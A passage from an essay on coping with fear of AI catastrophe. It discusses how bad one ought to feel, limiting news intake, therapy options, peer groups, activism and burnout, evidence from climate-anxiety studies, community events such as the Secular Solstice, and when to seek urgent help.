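
None of these methods settles how bad a person ought to feel. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, thinks many people act as if they had a duty to keep an accurate "grim-o-meter", a gauge of how terrible things are. They behave like a film detective who grows grimmer as the danger to a kidnapped child increases and can relax only when the child is safe.

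Soares tells them to keep the gauge but disconnect it from the state of the world. His argument goes like this.

1. Grimness is useful because it helps people concentrate on hard work in front of them.
2. The gauge has perhaps seven settings, or twelve on a good day, and the world contains billions of people and countless disasters.
3. If it tracked the world, it would either stay at maximum or swing about with distant events that have little to do with the person's day.
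4. So people should set it by the task at hand, and turn it down when they have a chance to rest.

On this view, a woman can read about AI risk in the morning, feel determined to do something about it, and thoroughly enjoy a picnic that afternoon.

Other writers defend feeling bad about bad things. Scammell and DivineMango put Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Feeling Rational* in this group. The essay argues that emotions come from beliefs, and that an emotion is irrational if it rests on a mistaken belief or careless thinking. Calm therefore needs as much justification as fear. If a hot iron is coming towards your face and you are calm because you think it is cold, your calm is irrational. If Yudkowsky dreams that his dead brother is alive and wakes up sad, his sadness is rational because no truth could remove it.

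Three people who have read the same forecasts show where these views differ. Laura thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe and still enjoys a picnic. Ahmed gives the same estimate, but grief keeps him awake most nights. Peter is calm because he has told himself, without checking, that researchers have already solved the problem.

| | By usefulness (Soares) | By belief (*Feeling Rational*) |
|---|---|---|
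| Laura's calm | Good, since she can work and rest | No mistake, since she believes nothing false |
| Ahmed's grief | A problem, since it wears him out | Rational, if his estimate is sound |
| Peter's calm | Pleasant, but it may stop him acting | A mistake, since he didn't check |

Both sides can therefore approve of Laura. Yudkowsky's *Feeling Rational* defends the right to feel sad about sad things, but its test doesn't require her to feel sad all day. Scammell and DivineMango support detaching mood from the odds by quoting the writer TurnTrout, who asks for the theorem "which says I must be downtrodden", and Yudkowsky's essay contains no such theorem.

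They differ over Ahmed. If true beliefs are enough to justify a feeling, he has made no mistake. If feelings exist to help people live and act, his grief does not serve that purpose, however accurate his beliefs are. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* takes the second view in its reply to Yudkowsky's essay. So did a reader who had learned from David Burns's self-help book *Feeling Good* to ask of any anger, "Does it benefit me or hurt me to feel anger?"

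Ahmed doesn't have to choose, because a feeling can be warranted without being useful. His case is hard only if he believes that he must grieve whenever grief is justified.

Some people think a person who is cheerful about a 50% risk hasn't really understood it. Their best argument is that emotions get people to act and help them notice what matters. One reader of *Feeling Rational* said that anger about sexual violence had made them passionate about preventing it. But the reader also had to keep the anger from turning into a wish to punish offenders when that wouldn't help victims.

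Feelings also don't always change when beliefs do. Another reader, a skier, knew that their terror on safe slopes was irrational and felt it anyway. Telling people to feel less may work no better than telling them to feel more. Scammell and DivineMango pass on a warning for those who try too hard to feel less, that ignoring "useless" emotions isn't the same as dealing with them.

### Looking away on purpose

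If there is no duty to feel terrible, a person might reasonably choose not to think about the danger often. In December 2022, at a winter gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area, Clara Collier read aloud a passage by C. S. Lewis on living with the atomic bomb. Lewis told his readers that they had all been sentenced to death before anyone built the bomb, and that scientists had only added one more way to die early. If the bomb came, he wanted them to be "doing sensible and human things", such as teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis.

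Lewis's argument is more convincing about individual deaths than about extinction, because everyone who heard him was going to die but could expect other people to go on living. His practical advice applies to both. An evening of worry prevents neither extinction nor old age, while ordinary tasks such as bathing the children are still useful.

Ruby firmly opposes ignoring the danger from AI, and argues that someone who believes in the danger but never thinks about it acts just like someone who doesn't believe in it. Ruby blames the danger itself on people who think whatever is comfortable, and doesn't want to join them. Ruby considers some ways of feeling better legitimate, such as making the world safer, correcting a mistaken belief or remembering good things that are also true, but rules out self-deception and any distraction that makes a person worse at dealing with the real problem.

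Ruby doesn't recommend thinking about doom all the time, but thinks nearly everyone on Earth spends far too little time on it. Since Ruby expects to get the amount wrong, it seems better to think about it slightly too much, even if it hurts.

People who face the danger to stay honest may also become more pessimistic than the evidence justifies, because uncertainty is painful. Ruby, for example, feels tempted to conclude that doom is certain because bad news would then hurt less.

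Hutchinson, by contrast, chose to assess the danger to her son analytically rather than dwell on her fear for him. She reminds herself that her duty is to help improve the world, and that she can do this without feeling its sadness.

Her choice passes most of Ruby's test. She hasn't changed her beliefs to feel better, and she still looks for ways the future could go wrong. Unlike David, she doesn't change the subject or insist that the danger can't be real. The reader who craved ignorance is a harder case, because a person who forgets about the danger altogether can't respond if it grows. That risk may be worth taking for someone who has no plans to work on AI and whose worry is ruining their marriage.

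Ruby and Hutchinson still disagree about whether people can learn anything from feelings that they can't learn from instruments. Carlsmith's experience supports Ruby's side, since imagining his future fear led him to raise his estimate of the risk. But he needed to learn that only once, and a person who has already faced the fear and corrected their estimate may gain little by going back to it every night.

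Hutchinson also worries that she would break if she looked too hard. Duleba, who also fears for her children, has looked and found that the pain passes. That should give some hope to people who have never dared to try, but Duleba had years of experience as a therapist, and others may not recover as quickly. A parent who wants to try could start with a few minutes, with a friend nearby, and stop if it becomes too much.

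## Coping through limits on news, therapy, action and company

People who get AI news on their phones all day find it hard to think about the danger for only a few minutes. Many people find a habit easier to change than an attitude, so therapists and campaigners often recommend practical changes such as reading less news, getting treatment, doing something useful and spending time with people. Researchers have tested several of these on other kinds of distress, but hardly ever on people who fear an AI catastrophe.

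### How checking keeps fear going

A woman finishes work at ten and opens a social media app to relax. The third post is about a new AI model. She reads the replies to find out whether it matters, feels her chest tighten and searches for someone who thinks it doesn't matter. She finds one and feels better for a few minutes, but then wonders what else she has missed and doesn't go to bed until one.

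On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Spencer Greenberg said that people often open social media to rest or to escape a worry, and end up more alert than before. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that watching a danger approach may also feel safer than being surprised by it. The habit probably persists because searching brings a few minutes of relief, so people learn that it works.

Reading frightening news every day may not make her less afraid. Facing a fear often weakens it, but Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified. The friend constantly checks the weather before a flight, and if it looks doubtful he cancels or travels another way. From each safe landing he learns only that flying is safe if he checks constantly and the weather is perfect, so he needs to check again next time.

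The woman with the phone may be learning a similar rule. She checks it every evening and is still alive the next morning, but she never finds out what a week without checking would be like.

Rodriguez objected that flying is safe and AI may not be. The woman can still learn from a quiet week that checking wasn't protecting her and that she can bear not knowing, even though the week can't show her that AI is harmless. Greenberg thinks that at least 97% of the time, a stressful article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. That number is a guess, and AI has produced plenty of real surprises in 2026, but even those rarely require most readers to do anything that night.

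### One trusted source

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. He reasons that if something isn't the top story, he probably doesn't need to know about it. People who work on AI do need to keep up, and he advises them to choose a few good sources and ignore everything else.

He compares this to Getting Things Done, a productivity method in which people record every task in one system. Once they trust the system, they can stop worrying that they have forgotten something. In the same way, a reader who trusts a weekly newsletter to mention anything important has a good reason not to check the news on the other six days.

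Jo recommends much the same to patients with AI anxiety, and also advises against repeated searches before bed or when they already feel anxious. Greenberg also suggests replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need. If the woman scrolls because she is tired, a walk or a call to a friend might work, but answering emails won't.

Nobody seems to have tested limits on AI news in a trial. The nearest good evidence is about social media in general. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect, and they knew less about the news. By extrapolation, someone who spends three hours a night reading about extinction might gain more than the average Facebook user.

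### Blocking the subject entirely

In *If you think AGI/superintelligence might be near, how do you deal?* (2023), a parent asked users of the discussion site MetaFilter how to get through daily life while expecting enormous changes from AI. The parent didn't want to hear reasons to doubt the forecasts. One person with the same fear had blocked Twitter, LessWrong, a forecasting site and anyone who posted about AI, and considered this necessary rather than "virtuous". This person coped better with dread by trying to enjoy life now.

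Someone who blocks the subject may be late to hear about something they could act on, such as a change in their own line of work or a vote on AI policy. Reminders also get through, especially now that AI is in office software and on the evening news. And avoidance can keep fear going, just as checking does. Someone who feels safe only because he never looks could be upset for days by a conversation he overhears on a train.

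He could reduce the first drawback by asking a friend to tell him about anything he needs to act on. A complete block for a month, while he gets his sleep back, is also less risky than a permanent one.

### When a therapist argues with the fear

The psychotherapist who described Alex, the engineer who stopped seeing the point of flossing, also describes Bella, an anxious person who recently learned that nobody knows for sure how to align AGI. She feels she can do nothing about it and can't tell whether she has one year left or five. She went to a therapist, who treated her fear as irrational. This made her more anxious, because now even her therapist didn't understand her.

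Many therapists use an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in which the patient lists the evidence for and against a distressing thought. For example, a man whose friend hasn't answered a text may think the friend no longer likes him. When he lists the evidence, he remembers that the friend is always slow to reply, and he feels better.

Greenberg thinks this exercise is unhelpful for people who have already weighed the evidence on existential risk carefully and concluded that the danger is real. They may also know more about it than the therapist, so the session can turn into a debate that leaves them more convinced.

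The exercise may still help someone who has read only one side. When a LessWrong user wrote about having nightmares about AI, another user suggested looking for weak points in the argument, since anyone who mostly hears the case for doom will come to expect it. Bella was new to the subject, so she may not have read the critics. Her therapist could also have used the exercise on thoughts that weren't about the odds, such as "I can't cope without knowing how long we have."

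### The treatments Jo proposes

CBT, the first of three talking therapies in Jo's review, addresses habits such as overestimating probabilities, all-or-nothing thinking and noticing only the evidence that confirms a fear. Jo's examples are mostly about work. A patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" learns to think instead that AI may automate some tasks but that human judgement and ethical responsibility will still matter. Patients who avoid AI practise with small tasks, such as asking it to summarise a document. That could help Martin, who stays away from the office because his colleagues use AI, but it can't settle whether superintelligence would be safe.

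Reassurance that depends on what AI can't do may also stop working. The LessWrong user with the nightmares had stayed fairly calm for a few years, mostly by relying on reasons why language models would never lead to superintelligence. Then, within a few weeks, those reasons stopped feeling convincing.

Acceptance and commitment therapy avoids this problem because it doesn't require the patient to believe anything in particular about AI. Bella and her therapist could use it while disagreeing completely about the risk. Jo's version teaches a patient to replace "I will fail because of AI" with "I am having the thought that I will fail because of AI". This creates some distance from the thought without settling whether it is true. The therapist then asks which relationships and roles the patient wants to keep up, and what worthwhile thing they could do today even while anxious.

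Jo's third proposal, meaning-centred psychotherapy, is for people who have tied their worth to one role, often a job, and helps them find meaning in other parts of life. The psychiatrist William Breitbart and his colleagues developed it for people with advanced cancer. In their 2015 trial with 253 patients, those in meaning-centred groups had less depression and hopelessness afterwards than those in ordinary support groups. The result is encouraging because the threat to these patients' lives was real.

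Jo reports no trial of any of these treatments on fear of an AI catastrophe, and says that studies of treatment for any kind of AI anxiety are limited. Fear that cancer will return is a useful comparison, because a therapist can't promise a patient that it won't. In 2017 Phyllis Butow and her colleagues published a trial of 222 cancer survivors with a strong fear of recurrence. Some had therapy that taught them to monitor themselves less, respond differently to worry and spend more time on what they valued. The rest had relaxation training. Fear fell more in the therapy group, and the difference remained six months later.

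A similar therapy might well help Bella, but cancer survivors have doctors who can examine them and scans that can come back clear, and she has no equivalent.

### Peer groups and their results

Therapy is expensive, and many people can't find a therapist who has heard of AI risk. *12 weeks to feel better and do more good* advertises cheaper support for effective altruists in online groups of six to eight people, who meet for eight weeks and hold a reunion in the twelfth. Members spend four to six hours a week on exercises drawn from CBT, acceptance-based therapy and mindfulness, and pay what they can. The non-profit that runs the groups trains and supervises the volunteers who lead them.

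Rethink Wellbeing's *how the cbt lab amplifies effective altruists impact* estimates that people who completed the 2024 programme gained the equivalent of eight productive hours a week. Participants worked 2.7 hours more on average. The other 5.2 hours, about two-thirds of the gain, come from their own judgement that they had become about 19% more productive. The estimate covers only 48 of the 59 people who started. A reader of *How to increase EAs productive hours by up to 35%* called the eight to nine hours reported for the previous year's programme "suspiciously high".

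The mental health results are more modest and easier to believe. Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, evaluated 218 participants from three years. Average depression scores fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points on a 24-point scale. Average anxiety scores fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points on a 21-point scale, but the fall was statistically significant in only one year.

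There was no comparison group, and people often sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, so some would have improved anyway. The programme also accepted effective altruists with many kinds of problems. It may help someone who dreads AI, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

### Does action relieve anxiety?

A long-time PauseAI volunteer in Arizona tells every new volunteer that "action is the antidote to anxiety". The volunteer explains that people feel less anxious about something when they are "happening to it rather than the reverse".

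For about a year from March 2023, the volunteer donated money, helped with projects and volunteered online, but kept getting more anxious. One evening they sobbed in the shower, feeling that the world was going to end and that they weren't doing enough. They then started a local group alone and began handing out flyers. They expected strangers to mock them, but nearly everyone was nice, and they had fun. After one meeting with the volunteer, a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency.

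The volunteer still thinks everyone will more likely than not die soon. They now feel depressed when they don't act. When they do act, they feel anxious, but the anxiety is about giving presentations and talking to people.

The volunteer's first year of action didn't help, but what came later did. The new work may have helped because it was face to face and had visible results, or because the volunteer no longer felt they were holding back. They might also have recovered with time. One person's story isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

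Some people in Greenberg's survey also said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple of them complained that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health.

Greenberg connects this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression. Depressed people stop doing things they used to enjoy, which makes them feel worse and do even less. In the treatment, they predict how much they will enjoy an activity, do it anyway and rate it afterwards. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. In a 2016 British trial with 440 depressed adults, behavioural activation from junior mental health workers did about as well as CBT from trained psychotherapists. The activity doesn't have to address the cause of the despair, so a man who has given up because of AI could start with a swim or lunch with his brother.

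### What young people's climate worries can teach

The best evidence on how people cope with a threat to the whole world comes from studies of climate change. The Swedish psychologist Ojala (2012), in *How do children cope with global climate change?*, asked 293 twelve-year-olds what they did or thought when something reminded them of the problem. Some looked for things they could do about it (problem-focused coping). Some told themselves it was exaggerated or wouldn't affect Sweden (a kind of emotion-focused coping). Others found reasons for hope, such as trust in scientists or the fact that more people now took the problem seriously (meaning-focused coping).

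In *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, Ojala (2013) repeated the study with 321 older pupils. The table shows correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

| | Looking for things to do | Finding reasons for hope | Playing the problem down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for the environment | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.49 |
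| Worry about climate change | 0.55 | 0.33 | −0.47 |
| Feeling anxious or low in general | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Satisfaction with life | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Pupils who looked for things to do acted and worried the most. They were also slightly more anxious or low in general, though this link accounts for only about 3% of the differences between pupils. Those who played the problem down worried less and did less. Finding reasons for hope was the only way of coping that went with both more action and more satisfaction.

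The twelve-year-olds' answers suggest that these ways of coping work best together. Among children who found few reasons for hope, those who looked hardest for things to do felt clearly worse than the others, but this link almost disappeared among children who found many reasons.

Ojala couldn't tell what caused what. Looking for solutions may make children worry, or already worried children may look harder for solutions. Cheerful children may also find it easier to trust scientists.

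The hopeful pupils are also harder to copy when the danger is AI. Their statements included "I trust the politicians" and one about trusting scientists to find a solution. Someone who has read that employees of AI companies fear their own models can't simply decide to feel that trust, and Ojala doesn't recommend naive trust. But they could truthfully say that more people now take the danger seriously, or find meaning in their work for others whatever the odds.

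*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, published November 2026) surveyed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35 three times over a year, comparing environmental activists and volunteers with others. After six months, the activists' and volunteers' well-being had improved and they felt more connected to other people, but they were more distressed about climate change. After a year, that distress had fallen below its starting level, and they had kept a smaller gain in well-being.

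This fits the Arizona volunteer's story well, and suggests that feeling worse in the first few months doesn't necessarily mean action is bad for someone. But the participants had chosen activism before the study began. They may already have been sociable or resilient, and a frightened newcomer might do worse.

Acting alone seems to help less than acting with others. According to the University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*, pro-environmental behaviour alone can increase distress, because no individual can solve the problem. The university recommends building young people's hope and their trust that communities can act. An individual can do even less about AI, since there is no equivalent of cycling to school, and most of the useful options involve joining other people.

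### When nothing feels like enough

Action does not always relieve distress. Many of the people who act most are distressed, as the burnout and guilt in Greenberg's survey show. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* (2026) reports that the more engaged environmental activists worried more and had poorer mental health than the less engaged.

Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, interviewed five people who had stopped or cut back their activism because of stress. One of them, Hazel, had been optimistic before joining and had tried not to think about the worst facts, which became impossible once activism meant facing them every day. Others kept asking why so few people were helping. Sunny reasoned that if only 20 people were ever active, the workload could never shrink. Beppo wished others had taken on more responsibility,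 but didn't say he wished he had taken on less.

Lord and his colleagues cite an estimate that 50–60% of activists burn out. The figure includes anyone who has to step back for a while because of stress, so many may return.

People who work on AI can fall into the same reasoning. One person in Greenberg's survey wrote that because the world's needs are effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Some work frantically while they are afraid, then collapse and feel guilty about resting. The psychotherapist who described Bella also describes a student, Dmitry, who thought about AI safety all the time, burned out and then became depressed because he could no longer work on it.

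Greenberg compares this to trying to win a race by sprinting the whole way. Olympic athletes schedule rest even if they care only about winning. He also borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel", such as guilt and self-criticism, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity or enjoying work with a friend. Dirty fuel often works for a while, so people are afraid to give it up. He suggests trying another motive on something small first.

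For most worried people, the safest action is probably a modest, regular commitment with others, such as one campaign meeting every two weeks. The PauseAI volunteer also tells anyone who is in acute crisis or making an unsustainable effort to put getting well first, since the work will go on while they recover.

### Friends who share the fear and friends who don't

Another of the psychotherapist's cases, Chang, works on AI safety but lives far from other people who do. He constantly checks what they post online and has a paperclip tattoo, after the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. At his aunt's birthday party he tried to explain the alignment problem to his family, who were a little curious, but he went home feeling that they didn't understand.

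Chang would probably benefit from friends who share his concern. One LessWrong user felt grim again after returning to the subject, and went to a PauseAI conference. Meeting people who took the danger seriously and were calm enough to do something about it helped. The user then invited friends home, told them about the risk and asked how they felt. An engineer from another safety-critical industry recalled that regular meetings with people at other companies, held only to solve technical problems, had also made the burden feel lighter.

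People who surround themselves with others who worry about AI may never get away from the subject. Someone who spent a summer among AI safety workers in the San Francisco Bay Area described colleagues discussing AI over lunch, housemates working on it and evening events about it. One newcomer there burned out quickly, apparently not just from long hours, and moved back towards a conventional career.

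Friends who don't share the fear offer a rest from it, and because they knew the person before it began, they may notice changes that colleagues miss. The writer who spent the summer in the Bay Area points out that a parent can believe the risk is real and still think their child is crazy to drop out of university. Someone like Chang may hear only the criticism and conclude that nobody understands.

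His aunt can be good company without agreeing with him about AI. He could tell her that he has been frightened and sleeping badly, which she will understand, and discuss the alignment problem another time.

### The Secular Solstice

Some people who share the fear also gather once a year for the Secular Solstice, a midwinter celebration for people without a religion. Raymond Arnold, who encouraged Yudkowsky to write about staying sane, started it in New York in 2011, and groups in several cities now hold their own. The evening usually starts with cheerful songs and grows more serious, with speeches about death and the dangers facing humanity, until the room is almost dark. Then the lights return and people sing about a better future. The gathering where Clara Collier read from C. S. Lewis was a Secular Solstice.

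An event like this brings people who grieve over AI together with many others who consider the grief legitimate, which rarely happens to them. It also ends at a set time, unlike an evening of scrolling. No one has measured its effect on fear, but there is some evidence that singing brings strangers together. Eiluned Pearce and her colleagues followed adult education classes for seven months and found that singing classes bonded faster than crafts or creative writing classes, although the others had caught up by the end.

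A solemn ceremony could also make the danger feel more certain than the evidence justifies. A newcomer who sees hundreds of people sitting silently in the dark may conclude that the group must be right, much as the students in the smoky room took their cue from people who stayed calm.

### Can company make fear worse?

Friends who talk over their problems again and again can become closer but also more anxious. Amanda Rose and her colleagues studied 813 American schoolchildren over six months, asking how much they did this. Children who did it a lot had closer friendships later, but the girls, unlike the boys, also became more anxious and depressed.

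Two friends who fear AI and meet every week to compare the latest forecasts may each leave feeling understood but more frightened. Communities can also reward distress, or at least overwork. Greenberg thinks some people keep competing for admiration past the point where anyone admires them.

Whether a group helps probably depends on what its members do when they meet. A good group lets people say they are scared, then moves on to making a plan or having dinner. Its members can lower their estimate of the risk or take three months off without losing their friends. Someone who regularly sleeps worse after meetings, or has stopped seeing anyone outside the group, would probably benefit from going less often.

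### When to get professional or urgent help

Anyone whose fear of AI has disrupted their sleep, work or relationships on most days for two weeks or more should see a doctor or therapist. So should people who can't stop checking the news, have withdrawn from others, or rely on alcohol or a chatbot to get through the day. They don't have to be sure the fear is excessive before seeking help.

Bella could tell a therapist at the start that she wants help with sleep and worry and doesn't want to debate AI. If the therapist keeps arguing, she can try another. The Mental Health Navigator, a directory for effective altruists, lists about 80 therapists and coaches, some of whom will already know the arguments. Peer groups can't replace professional help in a crisis. The trial of Rethink Wellbeing's programme excludes people in acute crisis, according to its registration, *global controlled trial on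 effects of an online self help program*.

Anyone having thoughts of suicide should get help the same day. People in the US can call or text 988, and people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone who has a plan, or fears they may act on the thoughts, should call emergency services (911 in the US, 999 in the UK, 112 across the European Union) or go to the nearest emergency department. Someone also needs urgent help if they hear voices, have barely slept for days but feel full of energy, or become certain that an AI is sending them personal messages.

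Someone worried about a friend should ask directly about suicide, which doesn't put the idea into anyone's head. If the answer is yes, they can leave the conversation about AI for later and should stay with the friend, move medicines and weapons out of reach, and call for help together.
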